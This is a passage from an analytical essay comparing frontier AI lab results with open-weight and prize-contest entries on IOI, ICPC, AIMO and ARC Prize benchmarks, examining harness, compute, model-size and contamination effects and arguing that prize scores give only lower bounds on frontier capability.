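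The hardest part for o1-ioi was choosing which of its programs to submit. At the 2024 IOI, with a limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. When OpenAI later raised the limit to 10,000, the model scored 362, just above the gold threshold. It had therefore written programs worth about 150 more points but had not submitted them in the contest.

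OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 396 points on the same problems within the 50-submission limit, using a much simpler procedure. OpenAI generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning, without clustering them.

### Two to three months behind at the gold threshold

The table compares results on the 2025 contests. OpenAI and Google took part under arrangements with the organisers, while the open-weight developers ran their models afterwards, on problems that were already public. None of the open-weight results was a prize entry.

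| System | Results published | IOI 2025 points out of 600 (gold from 438) | ICPC 2025 problems out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's systems | August and September 2025 | 533 | 12 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | September 2025 | – | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b with GenCluster | October 2025 | 447 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | December 2025 | 492 | 10 |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 | March 2026 | 439 | 10 |

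OpenAI announced its IOI score on 11 August 2025, and NVIDIA published the GenCluster result in mid-October, so the lag at the gold threshold was a little over two months. The lag grows to eight months if labs' own reruns of old problems count, because OpenAI published o3's gold-level score on the 2024 problems in February 2025. However, o3 and GenCluster worked on different years' problems.

gpt-oss-120b itself was available before OpenAI's August announcement. OpenAI had released the weights on 5 August, six days earlier. The two months therefore measure how long NVIDIA took to build and test a good way of using the model. As in AIMO3, the lag also depended on OpenAI's decision to publish a strong model.

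Scores differed considerably among the systems that reached gold. OpenAI's system scored 95 points above the threshold, gpt-oss-120b nine and Nemotron-Cascade 2 one. None of the open-weight systems in the table reached OpenAI's score of 533, so the lag at that level was longer than the lag at gold. DeepSeek's 492 came 16 weeks after OpenAI's result and was 41 points lower.

Running the models later also gave their developers some advantages. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b within days of the olympiad, so it could hardly have trained on the 2025 problems. However, NVIDIA could try different settings on problems whose official tests were available, which a live contestant cannot do. DeepSeek and Nemotron-Cascade 2 came out long enough after the contests that their training data could have included solutions, unless the developers filtered them out.

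For the ICPC, the lag in solving ten problems was about three months, from the contest on 4 September to DeepSeek's release on 1 December. Ten was a very high score. The winning team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 problems, and the teams in second and third place solved ten each (ICPC, 2025).

The ICPC lag is longer if measured from the release of a public model. eWeek's *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory* reports that OpenAI used GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model, and that both attempted the problems several times. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 produced correct answers to 11 of the 12 problems, and only the experimental model solved the last one. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, almost four months before DeepSeek's release. But the experimental model selected which programs to submit, so GPT-5 alone might not have scored 11.

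### What a compute cap would change

The open-weight results look relevant to prize contests because Nemotron-Cascade 2 has only 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. The AIMO3 teams showed that gpt-oss-120b also fits on a contest computer. However, a model that fits may still be unable to make enough attempts before time runs out.

gpt-oss-120b reached IOI gold with GenCluster by generating 5,000 candidates, and NVIDIA found that the score rose as the number of candidates increased. In AIMO3, Nitarach's entry made eight attempts at each problem with the same model, in less than six minutes per problem. If the same machine had five hours for the IOI's six problems, it would have 50 minutes for each. At the same rate, that is enough for about 70 attempts, even before allowing for the time needed to cluster and rank them. gpt-oss-120b passed the gold threshold by only nine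 points with 5,000 candidates, so it would very probably have missed gold under AIMO3's limits.

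## What else besides delay creates the gap?

Delay in the spread of capabilities is only one of at least seven things that affect the score gap between a lab system and a contest-legal entry. An accounting identity adds them up in points:

gap = A + M + C + H + T + E − P

| Term | What it counts |
|---|---|
| A, age of the base model | Points the entry loses because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones |
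| M, model size | Points it loses because the contest hardware holds only smaller open-weight models |
| C, inference compute | Points it loses because it has less computing time per problem |
| H, harness | Points it loses because the lab system runs in better software |
| T, test set | Points it loses because its problems were harder |
| E, noise | Points it loses through bad luck |
| P, specialisation | Points it gains because its team fitted it to the test |

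Any term can be negative. H, for example, is negative if the entry has the better harness. Calculating the terms means changing the lab system one thing at a time until it becomes the entry. Each term is the drop in score at one step, so the terms always add up to the measured gap.

The diffusion claim is about A. It could also cover M if the question is how soon a capability can run on a single graphics card, not just how soon anyone can download it.

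### Splitting the 30-point gap of 2025

Published scores allow a partial split of the gap between Poetiq's system and NVARC, the winning ARC Prize entry of 2025.

| Change, starting from Poetiq's 54% | New score | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Poetiq's software, leaving Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 23.0 |
| Go back to GPT-5 Pro, the best unmodified lab model at the contest deadline | 18.3% | 12.7 |
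| Switch to NVARC, on the same semi-private tasks | 27.64% | −9.3 |
| Score NVARC on the private tasks instead | 24.03% | 3.6 |

Poetiq's harness accounts for 23 of the 30 points. Another 12.7 come from comparing NVARC with a model that Google released 15 days after entries closed. The last 3.6 come from harder tasks and luck.

The −9.3 combines the effects of age, model size, computing time and specialisation. NVARC's base model had at most 4 billion parameters and the system spent $0.20 per task, so age, size and computing time probably lowered its score by many points. Specialisation more than made up for this. An entry can therefore lead the lab models on a test even when its base model is far behind theirs.

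The split between model and harness also depends on which model is the starting point. ARC Prize (2025) relays Poetiq's report that the same harness brought Claude Opus 4.5 to a similar score, at about $60 per task. Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% without the harness, so starting from that model would put the harness's contribution at about 16 points instead of 23.

### Why the order of changes matters

Two terms interact when the size of one depends on the other. ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 varied both the harness and the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

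| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The lowest and highest scores are 60 points apart. Changing the effort first adds 24.1 points, and then changing the harness adds the other 35.9. Changing the harness first adds 59.8 points, and then changing the effort adds 0.2. Neither order is more correct. Part of the interaction arises because a system that already scores 98.4% has almost nothing left to gain.

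One compromise is to average each term over every possible order, which game theorists call the Shapley value. Here it gives the harness about 48 points and the effort about 12. The identity has six terms apart from noise, so the full calculation needs scores for 64 combinations of conditions, and no contest has produced close to that many.

Another option is to report the interaction separately. *MedicalHarness* (2026), an evaluation of language models on medical tasks, does this by dividing the score of each run into five parts:

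score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the average over all runs, α is how far the model's average lies above or below μ, and β is the same for the harness. The interaction γ is what remains of the average for that pair of model and harness after subtracting μ, α and β. The last term, ε, is the variation of repeated runs around the pair's average.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) uses the same formula for the interaction. Across seven harnesses and 274 general tasks, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). Picking a separate harness for each model raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points over using one harness for all.

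Contest entries usually use weaker models than lab systems do, so a good harness might help them more. The evidence is mixed. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares a simple and a more complex harness on 300 software tasks. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the difference between the two harnesses shrank as the models improved. The pattern was less smooth with the DeepSeek models, possibly because a model can be too weak to use a complex harness.

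A harness that works better with one model can also work worse with another. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), the coding harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below two others when all three ran Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because of a limit on the length of each response. With a different model, OpenCode was ahead. A harness effect measured on a lab's model therefore can't be used reliably to correct for the harness in a contest entry.

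*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave the closed GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight Kimi K3 the same elaborate harness. One session of the model writes a solution, and an independent session checks it against the original problem and sends back objections. The writing session can look up facts in a prepared reference collection, and for mathematics a program checks the formal proof. Both models got full marks on the 2026 international olympiads in mathematics, physics and informatics. In chemistry, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.2 out of 100 and Kimi K3 97.1.

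Kimi K3 in this harness also matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol in a simpler one. A comparison that gave only the open model the better software would have shown no lag. However, the equal scores don't show that the models are equally capable, because even a stronger model can't score above full marks. Lean-Eval, a set of research-level theorems, would be a better test because it still leaves room for higher scores. The harness raised GPT-5.6's total there from 112 to 251 out of 304.

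### Model size and computing time

Nitarach's experiments in the third AIMO contest give the cleanest measurement of how much model size contributes to the gap. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on the same day, so age cannot explain a difference between them. Nitarach ran both on the same machine with the same five-hour limit and rules for choosing an answer.

| Model | Attempts per problem | Runs | Average score out of 50 |
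|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 21 | 39.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 3 | 31.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 | 3 | 28.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 1 | 26 |

With eight attempts each, the larger model solved about eight more problems. The three runs of the smaller model scored 35, 28 and 30, so the standard error of the difference is about two problems. The true difference is very unlikely to be zero, but it could be five or eleven.

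Going from three attempts to eight seems to have helped the smaller model, but going to 32 lowered its score to 26. Total time was fixed, so more attempts meant less time for each, and the share that reached the right answer fell from 61% to 52%. The score of 26 comes from a single run, so some of the drop may be bad luck. Without the time limit, extra attempts would not have had this effect.

Nitarach's system chose its answers by voting, giving more weight to attempts in which the model was more confident. A result the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 explains when voting works. If a system makes nine independent attempts and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 73% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance and all the wrong attempts give the same answer, the correct answer will win only 27% of the time.

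Voting can widen the difference between a strong model and a weak one. In this example, it turns a 20-point difference in single attempts into a 47-point one. In practice, wrong answers are usually more scattered, so a correct answer can win with less than half the votes.

Votes also count for less when the attempts tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the average correlation between their errors, N attempts are worth only

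N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6. Nitarach tried to lower the correlation by giving the attempts different instructions, such as starting with small cases or working backwards from the answer. Three mixtures of instructions scored 40, 40 and 38. An instruction to write code first looked promising with 41, but then scored 38 and 34. Nitarach puts the effect of prompts at about two points either way, a quarter of the effect of model size.

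The scores show that none of the prompts reliably helped. Nitarach's explanation is that the errors were already uncorrelated, because the estimated correlation was negative in all 19 cases where it could be calculated. But the formula used gives −1/(N − 1) for any problem on which some attempts succeed and others fail, whatever the true correlation is, so the estimates are not evidence about shared mistakes.

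The largest published test of extra computing on a lab system is still o3-preview's on ARC-AGI-1. Its second run used 172 times as much computing as the first (Willison, 2024) and gained about 1.6 points for each doubling. The AIMO2 teams likewise gained only one or two problems from using eight H100s.

Computing time mattered more for Qwen3.8-27B on ARC-AGI-2. Nguyen and Trinh at first lost about 15 points to the time limit, then recovered them all. The same limit could thus lower a score by about 15 points or hardly at all, depending on the harness and the training.

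### Two settings that tripled a score

ARC-AGI-3 games are long, so a model's score depends partly on what the harness lets it remember. OpenAI tested this on the public games in July 2026. GPT-5.6 had scored 13.3% with the official harness. After OpenAI changed two settings, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The first setting controlled whether GPT-5.6 kept its earlier reasoning. The model reasons in private messages before it acts, and the official harness deleted these after every move. It still had its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. With its earlier reasoning kept, it spent less time on each move and followed more consistent strategies.

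The second was compaction, which summarises a long history so the model can continue from the summary. The official harness instead dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. In a long game, the model lost its early observations, including whatever it had learned about the rules.

OpenAI gives results for the two settings together, so how much each contributed is unknown. It also sells the interface that provides them, so it had an interest in showing that they matter. But ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra with the provider adapter found an even larger difference in points.

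ARC Prize keeps a simple standard harness because, according to OpenAI, the organisers think it makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and comparisons between companies fairer. A harness that a company has tuned to its own model can hide a weakness that would reappear in other software. But a standard harness can disadvantage a model trained to work differently.

Astra's score of 99.9% on the hidden games needed both a better harness and a much better model. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in crediting the harness alone, because GPT-5.6 had similar help from OpenAI and scored only 38.3% on the public games.

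Contest teams can solve the memory problem themselves. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the first prize for papers in ARC Prize's 2026 contest with a system that keeps a complete record of what the model saw and did and lets the model search it with code. The system needs no special access to a lab's interface. In mathematics, better software can also replace much of the computing. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a method that more than doubled the expert-graded proof score of an earlier method, using the same base model and about a tenth of the budget.

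### Luck, and what the private leaderboard corrects

At 5.6% per run, the chance that Nitarach's unchanged system scores 42 or more at least once in 42 independent runs is

1 − (1 − 0.056)^42 ≈ 0.91

If the scores follow a normal curve, the best of 42 runs would average about 43, almost four points above the system's mean. Nitarach ran the unchanged system only 21 times and used the other submissions for experiments. The best of 21 runs should be about 42.5, and the actual best was 42.

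The runs may not have been fully independent. Nitarach suspects that some of the variation came from the shared machines, and a busy period could slow several runs in a row. In that case the chance of at least one 42 would be somewhat below 91%.

Luck on the public problems does not carry over to the private ones, so a system that scored 42 on the public problems should score about 39 on the private ones if the two sets are equally difficult. Tuning a system to the public problems also gives no advantage on the private leaderboard.

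Luck still affects the private scores, and the winner in a large field has usually had better luck than average. AIMO3's organisers reduced the effect of luck by averaging two runs of each submission. If the runs were independent, averaging would lower the standard deviation of Nitarach's scores from 1.7 to 1.2.

Rerunning a system cannot remove the luck of which problems the organisers chose. A system that solves 79% of problems of a certain kind will do better on some sets of 50 than on others. Its scores on different sets would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 problems, including the variation between runs. Part of this luck cancels out when a lab model and an entry take the same test, because an easy set helps both, but none of it cancels out when they take different tests.

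### Practice puzzles in the training data

ARC Prize hides the tasks it uses for scoring but publishes similar ones for practice, and both prize entrants and leading labs have trained on them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it helped. OpenAI employees have denied that the company fine-tuned the model specially for the test.

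A year later, the organisers found signs of the same thing in Gemini 3 Deep Think. They give models each grid as a table of numbers and do not mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. They concluded that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data. They believed that this was helping lab models on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but did not know by how much or whether it was deliberate.

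Hidden tasks prevent a model from memorising the answers, but they do less to prevent gains from public puzzles, because the hidden tasks resemble the public ones. The specialisation term in the identity, P, is therefore the entry's gain minus the lab model's. If public puzzles added 20 points to an entry and 10 to the lab model, P would be 10. If we assumed that lab models gained nothing from public puzzles, we would overestimate both their general reasoning and the delay.

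ARC Prize winners publish their solutions, and the 2025 solutions were public by December of that year. Any model with a later training cut-off (the date its training data ends) could have trained on them, including the labs' 2026 models. Some capability may therefore have spread from the contest to the labs, the opposite direction from the diffusion claim. Release dates are a poor substitute for cut-offs because two models released on the same day can have training data that ends many months apart.

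### An experiment that would isolate delay

A controlled comparison would use one set of hidden problems throughout, which makes the test-set term zero. It would then change the system one step at a time:

| Step | System | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lab models from a series of known dates, each in its best harness, with no cap | How the frontier score rose over time |
| 2 | The best open-weight model at the contest deadline, in its best harness, with no cap | Age of the base model |
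| 3 | The best open-weight model that fits on the contest machine, with no cap on time | Model size |
| 4 | The same model under the contest's time limit | Inference compute |
| 5 | The same model in the winning team's harness | Harness |
| 6 | The complete winning entry, including its fine-tuning | Specialisation |

Steps 1 and 2 give the delay, which is how many months after the leading labs the open-weight model reached its score. The later steps show how much the contest's limits and the team's work changed the result.

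Each step needs repeated runs. With Nitarach's standard deviation of 1.7, ten runs per system would give each average a standard error of about half a problem. Testing every combination of time limit, harness and fine-tuning on the small model would take eight sets of runs and would show how much the three interact. The organisers could not put a closed model on the contest machine, but they could limit how much text it produces or how much money is spent on each problem.

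The main practical difficulty is keeping the problems secret. The organisers would have to test all the closed models within a short period and then retire the problems. They would also need to start before the labs withdrew the older models.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design:

| Comparison | Closest existing experiment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lab models of different dates on the same hidden problems | ARC Prize's tests on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks | The labs' servers have received the tasks many times |
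| A lab model and complete entries on the same hidden problems | o3-preview and two AIMO2 entries | One lab model at one date |
| Complete entries with and without the compute cap | The same AIMO2 entries on eight H100s | The teams had chosen their models for the smaller machine |
| A large and a small model of the same age under the same cap | Nitarach's runs of the two gpt-oss models | Only three runs of the small model at eight attempts |
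| One open-weight model with and without a time limit | Qwen3.8-27B on ARC-AGI-2 | The harness differed as well |
| One model in two harnesses | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | A closed model, with no contest limits |
| One model with and without fine-tuning | Sakana AI's work on gpt-oss-120b | The team used its own problems |

ARC-AGI-2 is the closest to having a full set of runs, because ARC Prize has tested both lab models and unmodified open-weight models on the same 120 tasks. Two runs are missing for Yi-Chia Chen's winning 2026 entry, one of the base model without the fine-tuning and one of the complete system without the twelve-hour limit. Chen's solution is open source, so other researchers could prepare both versions, but ARC Prize would have to score them on the hidden tasks.

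## Why does a prize score bound frontier capability only from below?

Once a contest team has published its system, a leading lab can run it too. The lab's best possible score on that contest's problems is therefore at least as high as the winning score. It may be much higher, because the lab can also run systems that the rules exclude.

To put this formally, let K be the set of systems that meet the contest rules on a given date, and F the set of systems that a lab could run on that date. Let s(x) be the score of system x on the hidden problems. If every system in K is also in F, then

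max s(x) over F ≥ max s(x) over K ≥ the winning score

A lab that can run a prize entry can score at least as high as that entry, whatever its own models can do, because adding systems to a set can raise its highest score but cannot lower it. For example, NVARC scored 24.03% in 2025, so Google could score about 24% on those tasks by running NVARC's code, though this doesn't show that Gemini could.

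The argument needs four premises:

| Premise | What fails without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores refer to the same test | The bound holds only for the entry's own problems | NVARC scored 24.03% on the private tasks and 27.64% on the semi-private ones |
| Others can reproduce the entry | The lab may score less with the same code | NVARC passes: its released model averaged 28.96% on the semi-private tasks when Nguyen and Trinh reran it |
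| The score was not luck | The bound is too high | Nitarach's AIMO3 system scored 42 once but averaged 39.3 |
| The lab has the code | The lab may not know how to match the score | MindsAI never published the system that scored 55.5% in 2024 |

A margin of error accounts for some of the luck in a score. Yi-Chia Chen's 91.25% in 2026 came from 120 tasks, so its standard error is 2.6 points. The lower bound for new tasks of the same kind is then about 87%, with 95% confidence. The same calculation lowers NVARC's 24% to about 18%. Even these bounds are slightly too high, since winners tend to have been lucky.

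The premise about code fails for a short time every year. ARC Prize requires teams to publish their code before it announces the results, so anyone can run the winning system by the time of the announcement. Until a team publishes, a lab may not know how the system works. In 2025 and 2026, this period could have lasted up to 32 days, from the deadline to the announcement.

That delay affects only claims about a particular lab. If the frontier means the most capable systems in existence, the winning entry is one of them, so its score is a lower bound on frontier capability as soon as the entry runs.

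### Why there is no upper bound

A winning score would be an upper bound on frontier capability only if the best system had entered the contest. The compute cap keeps out the largest models, and the publication rule gives labs a strong reason not to enter. ARC Prize offered $2 million across its three tracks in 2026, but a lab that won with its best model would have had to let anyone use that model.

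The winning score in a prize can be far below what a leading lab's model can achieve. Two weeks after the 2024 results, even the cheaper run of OpenAI's o3-preview beat the winning ARC score by more than 20 points. OpenAI never sold that version, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was weaker, so testing the released model would not have shown what the company had achieved four months earlier.

A lab can also have a stronger model that outsiders have never tested. In November 2026 a startup, Physical Superintelligence (PSI), announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed almost two decades earlier. The conjecture states that if a low-degree polynomial takes bits as inputs, has values between 0 and 1, and varies a fair amount, then flipping some single bit must change its value noticeably on average. It follows that a quantum computer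 cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running copies of a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run. The proof checker Lean accepted it. Specialists had worked on the problem for years, and a group at Stanford had settled a special case only that August.

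PSI told Aaronson about the proof weeks before announcing it, and he had to keep it secret (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). The proof therefore already existed when ARC Prize closed to entries on 2 November, but almost nobody outside PSI knew about it. No prize score could have revealed it, since the model could not enter and none of the contests involves writing research proofs.

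The proof does not show how much stronger the non-public model is than Anthropic's public ones. Aaronson does not know how much PSI's software contributed, and a public model might have succeeded with the same software. But in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson mentions another case, an internal OpenAI model that solved ten significant open problems in mathematics and computer science.

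Unreleased systems can be missing from capability indexes too. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no index score.

### Published lab scores are lower bounds too

A lab's published score is the result of running a model with particular software and settings. Someone else may get more out of the same model. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 got three very different scores on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3:

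| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with two settings changed | 38.3% |
| Schema, by Zeng and colleagues | 95.35% |

Zeng and colleagues reran every game where the model had scored below 80, using more reasoning effort, and kept the better result. The reruns raised the score somewhat but cannot account for most of the 82-point difference. All three numbers are minimums for what GPT-5.6 could do on those games, and the first was a very poor guide to the third.

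Low scores had already led people to look for faults in the models. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the model's 7.8% on the hidden games "scandalous". In the spring, ARC Prize had studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, ARC Prize attributed those scores to three recurring reasoning errors. OpenAI saw similar confusion in GPT-5.6 and traced much of it to the harness. It did not rerun the two older models, so the models themselves may have caused some of their errors.

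Scores also depend on reasoning effort. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 35.2% with reasoning switched off and 62.7% at maximum effort. Maximum effort was also the cheapest of the six settings tested. Someone who saw only the low-effort result would have badly underestimated a model that scored 99.9% with the provider adapter.

The measured score gap, G = S_F − S_B, is therefore a difference between two lower bounds. Let M_F and M_B be the highest scores that the labs and the contest teams could have reached on the same date with the best methods available. The true gap is

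M_F − M_B = G + (M_F − S_F) − (M_B − S_B)

Each bracket is the number of points that one side could have scored but did not. The measured gap equals the true gap only if the two brackets are equal, and nobody knows the size of either. A contest entry that scored 30% on the public games in July 2026 would have been 17 points ahead of GPT-5.6 in the official harness, 8 points behind it in OpenAI's harness and 65 points behind it in Schema.

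Contest teams, too, can score below what their models and hardware allow, as NVARC did when it won in 2025. A program that Case and Danger added to NVARC's solution raised its score on the live standings by about four points and used less than five minutes of the machine's twelve hours.

Published scores can also give the wrong sign for the gap between what labs and contest teams could score. NVARC was ahead of every unmodified lab model when the 2025 contest closed, but Jeremy Berman had already scored higher in September with a search built on Grok 4. Labs could therefore have beaten NVARC's score with a model they already sold. Once NVARC's code was public, they could also have run it themselves, so from then on the true gap was at least zero.

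### When the bound adds information

A prize score adds information about frontier capability when it beats every published lab score on the same test. The 2024 ARC winner beat all the unmodified lab models, raising the known minimum by about 35 points. That minimum remained useful for two weeks after the results, until o3-preview surpassed it. It added nothing for anyone who also counted Berman's search on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did equally well.

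In 2025 the lower bound was out of date before most people could use it, because Google released Gemini 3 Pro before the winners were announced. The 2026 winners didn't raise the lower bound on either test, because lab models had already scored higher on both by the deadline. Their scores did provide new information about cost, since nobody had previously shown that a system could pass 90% on ARC-AGI-2 for about twenty cents a task.

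When no lab model has taken a test, the winning score is the only available lower bound on frontier capability. That is true of the Konwinski Prize, but its winning score of 7.5% is too low to be very useful, because few people in 2025 doubted that the leading labs' systems could fix at least one in thirteen new software bugs.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

Some contests award their largest prize only if an entry reaches a threshold score. An unclaimed prize shows only that no eligible entry reached that score, so AI may still be able to do the task.

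The 2024 ARC Prize shows that a frontier model can score higher than any prize entry. No team came close to the 85% needed for the grand prize, yet o3-preview passed it two weeks after the results. ARC Prize credited the model with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family", so the organisers did not treat their unclaimed prize as the limit of what AI could do.

ARC Prize's public statements a year later were easier to misread. It wrote on its home page, "AGI remains unsolved. New ideas still needed", and announced that the grand prize remained unclaimed. (ARC Prize defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.) A reader could easily take the unclaimed prize as evidence that AI lacked some essential idea.

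In a longer analysis, ARC Prize argued more carefully that reaching 85% had become mainly a matter of engineering, but that doing so at the contest's low cost still needed new science. By November 2026, four contest teams had passed 85% within the cost limit. The winners may have needed new ideas to do this, but nobody could have told from the unclaimed 2025 prize that they would succeed within a year.

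NVIDIA, whose employees won that contest, made a related mistake when it described the competition as something many in the field treat as a "real-time pulse check" on humanity's progress towards AGI. The organisers had already verified a score of 54% for Poetiq's system when they announced NVIDIA's win with 24%.

The $700,000 ARC-AGI-3 grand prize also went unclaimed in 2026. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had by then scored 100% on that benchmark with the provider adapter.

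A claimed prize can also mislead by making an ability look newer than it is. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI grand prize, with results announced on 4 December. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 89.2% on 9 June, so using the prize to date AI's ability to pass 85% would give a date almost six months too late.

An unclaimed prize is still some evidence of inability, because a prize is certain to go unclaimed if no AI can do the task. How much evidence depends on u, the probability that the prize goes unclaimed even though some AI system could have reached the threshold. By Bayes' rule,

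odds of inability afterwards = odds beforehand × 1/u

Lab systems are known to have reached the top threshold around the time of four contests: ARC Prize 2024, AIMO2 and both ARC tracks in 2026. Contestants claimed the top prize in only one, ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, so u is about three quarters. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AI could not do a task should therefore raise that to only 57% after the prize goes unclaimed. Four contests are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that an unclaimed prize is only weak evidence that AI cannot do the task.

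### Does the winner mark the limit of efficiency?

The best argument for treating prize scores as an upper bound is that labs, which can spend hundreds of dollars on a task, lose much of that advantage when limited to twenty cents. Thousands of teams compete to get the most out of the same machine, so the winner may be close to the best that anyone, including a lab, could do for that money. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists contest entries separately and describes them as efficient systems built specifically for the prize.

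The 2025 results support this view. Gemini 3 Pro, the first unmodified lab model to beat NVARC's score, cost about four times as much per task, and no published lab result matched that score at NVARC's cost.

ARC-AGI-3 also offers some support. Tufa Labs won with 72.56% on a single graphics card. In ARC Prize's results table, the labs' smaller, faster models scored much lower, with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35.00% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%. But a better harness might have raised those scores considerably.

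On ARC-AGI-2, a general-purpose model came much closer: Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.2% in September 2026, two months before the contest closed. Chen's 91.25% is two points higher, which is within the margin of error. If Gemini 3.8 Flash cost twenty cents a task or less, a lab had already matched the winner's efficiency with an ordinary product.

ARC Prize's table does not give that cost, but the contest machine allows a rough comparison. Nguyen and Trinh could generate 21 million tokens in a $50 run, or about $2.40 per million. A lab model that sells for less than this can produce more text for the same money, and it may also need less text to solve a puzzle. If the lab makes a profit on each token, it can run the model for less than its customers pay.

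The winning entry may also score lower than the contest machine allows. Case and Danger improved on NVARC's system with the same hardware, as did Nguyen and Trinh. In 2025 NVARC finished more than seven points ahead of the second team, which would be surprising if strong teams had all reached the machine's limit. Four teams finished above 85% in 2026, so that year's winner may well have been closer to the limit.

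The largest uncertainty is that the leading labs have not entered these contests, so no published result shows what one could score with a serious attempt. A lab could use its best unreleased model to prepare training material, design a small model for the contest machine and fit it to the puzzles. OpenAI did not design gpt-oss-120b for any prize, but the model shows that a leading lab can build a strong model for a single graphics card.

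Efficiency also has a narrow meaning here, because the cap covers only the final run and excludes the cost of preparing the system. A hypothetical $50,000 spent on preparation would add about $208 per task over 240 tasks, but only five cents per task over a million. A specialised entry can therefore be an expensive way to solve a few hundred puzzles even if it is the cheapest way to solve a very large number of similar ones.

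The winning score is thus a good estimate of the best publicly known performance at the contest's price on the closing date, at least for 2025. But it is another lower bound on what anyone could do at that price.

### One test at a time

Each of these bounds applies only to the test that produced it. NVARC trained its model on 3.26 million examples of grid puzzles, so its score is weak evidence of how well the same model would write software or answer questions about law. Inferring a general ability from a test score requires assuming that only a system with that ability could have achieved the score, and specialised training makes this assumption unsafe.

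The assumption can fail for general-purpose models too. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding math problem, even though its official score on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games was below 8%. Conversely, ARC Prize does not regard GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on those games as proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most real-world problems.

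## Do prize entries show what small teams can do?

A published prize winner shows that anyone with the contest's hardware can run that system. It is weaker evidence that a small team could build one like it. NVIDIA employees won two of the contests, and every winner whose base model is known started from one that a larger organisation had trained. But the entries don't show everything small teams can do, because outside a contest a team can rent bigger machines or use the labs' models.

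### Running, building and using a capability

Diffusion of an AI capability can mean that more people can run it, more people can build it, or many people use it. These changes can happen years apart.

Running a winning entry requires its code, its weights and a suitable computer. NVARC published its training scripts, its practice puzzles and the notebooks it submitted, and a full run costs about $50 in computing. Other contestants have rerun the system and got similar scores. But the system is a solver for coloured-grid puzzles and has little use outside the contest.

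Building an entry covers everything before that run, including the choice of base model, the training data and the failed experiments. A winning entry shows that one team could build it with the people, computing power and earlier work it had. This is evidence of what small teams can do only if those resources were small.

Wide use is slower and depends on other things. In its report on the 2025 contest, ARC Prize cites OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that about 7% of ChatGPT's free users had tried its "thinking" mode. The organisers expected the technology of the time to take another five to ten years to spread, even within business. Prize work can reach ordinary users through a company's products. For example, NVIDIA used data and techniques from its AIMO2 entry to train its Llama Nemotron Ultra model. But a contest score doesn't show how many people use such a model, or for what.

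### How small were the winning teams?

| Contest | Team | People | Known preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize 2024, winner | The ARChitects | Three | – |
| AIMO2, 2025, winner | NemoSkills | Seven NVIDIA employees | 5.2 million practice solutions from two larger models |
| ARC Prize 2025, winner | NVARC | Two NVIDIA employees | 103,000 synthetic puzzles, expanded to 3.2 million |
| ARC Prize 2025, second place | The ARChitects | – | Up to 15,000–25,000 GPU-hours |
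| ARC Prize 2026, ARC-AGI-2 winner | Fields Model | Yi-Chia Chen | – |
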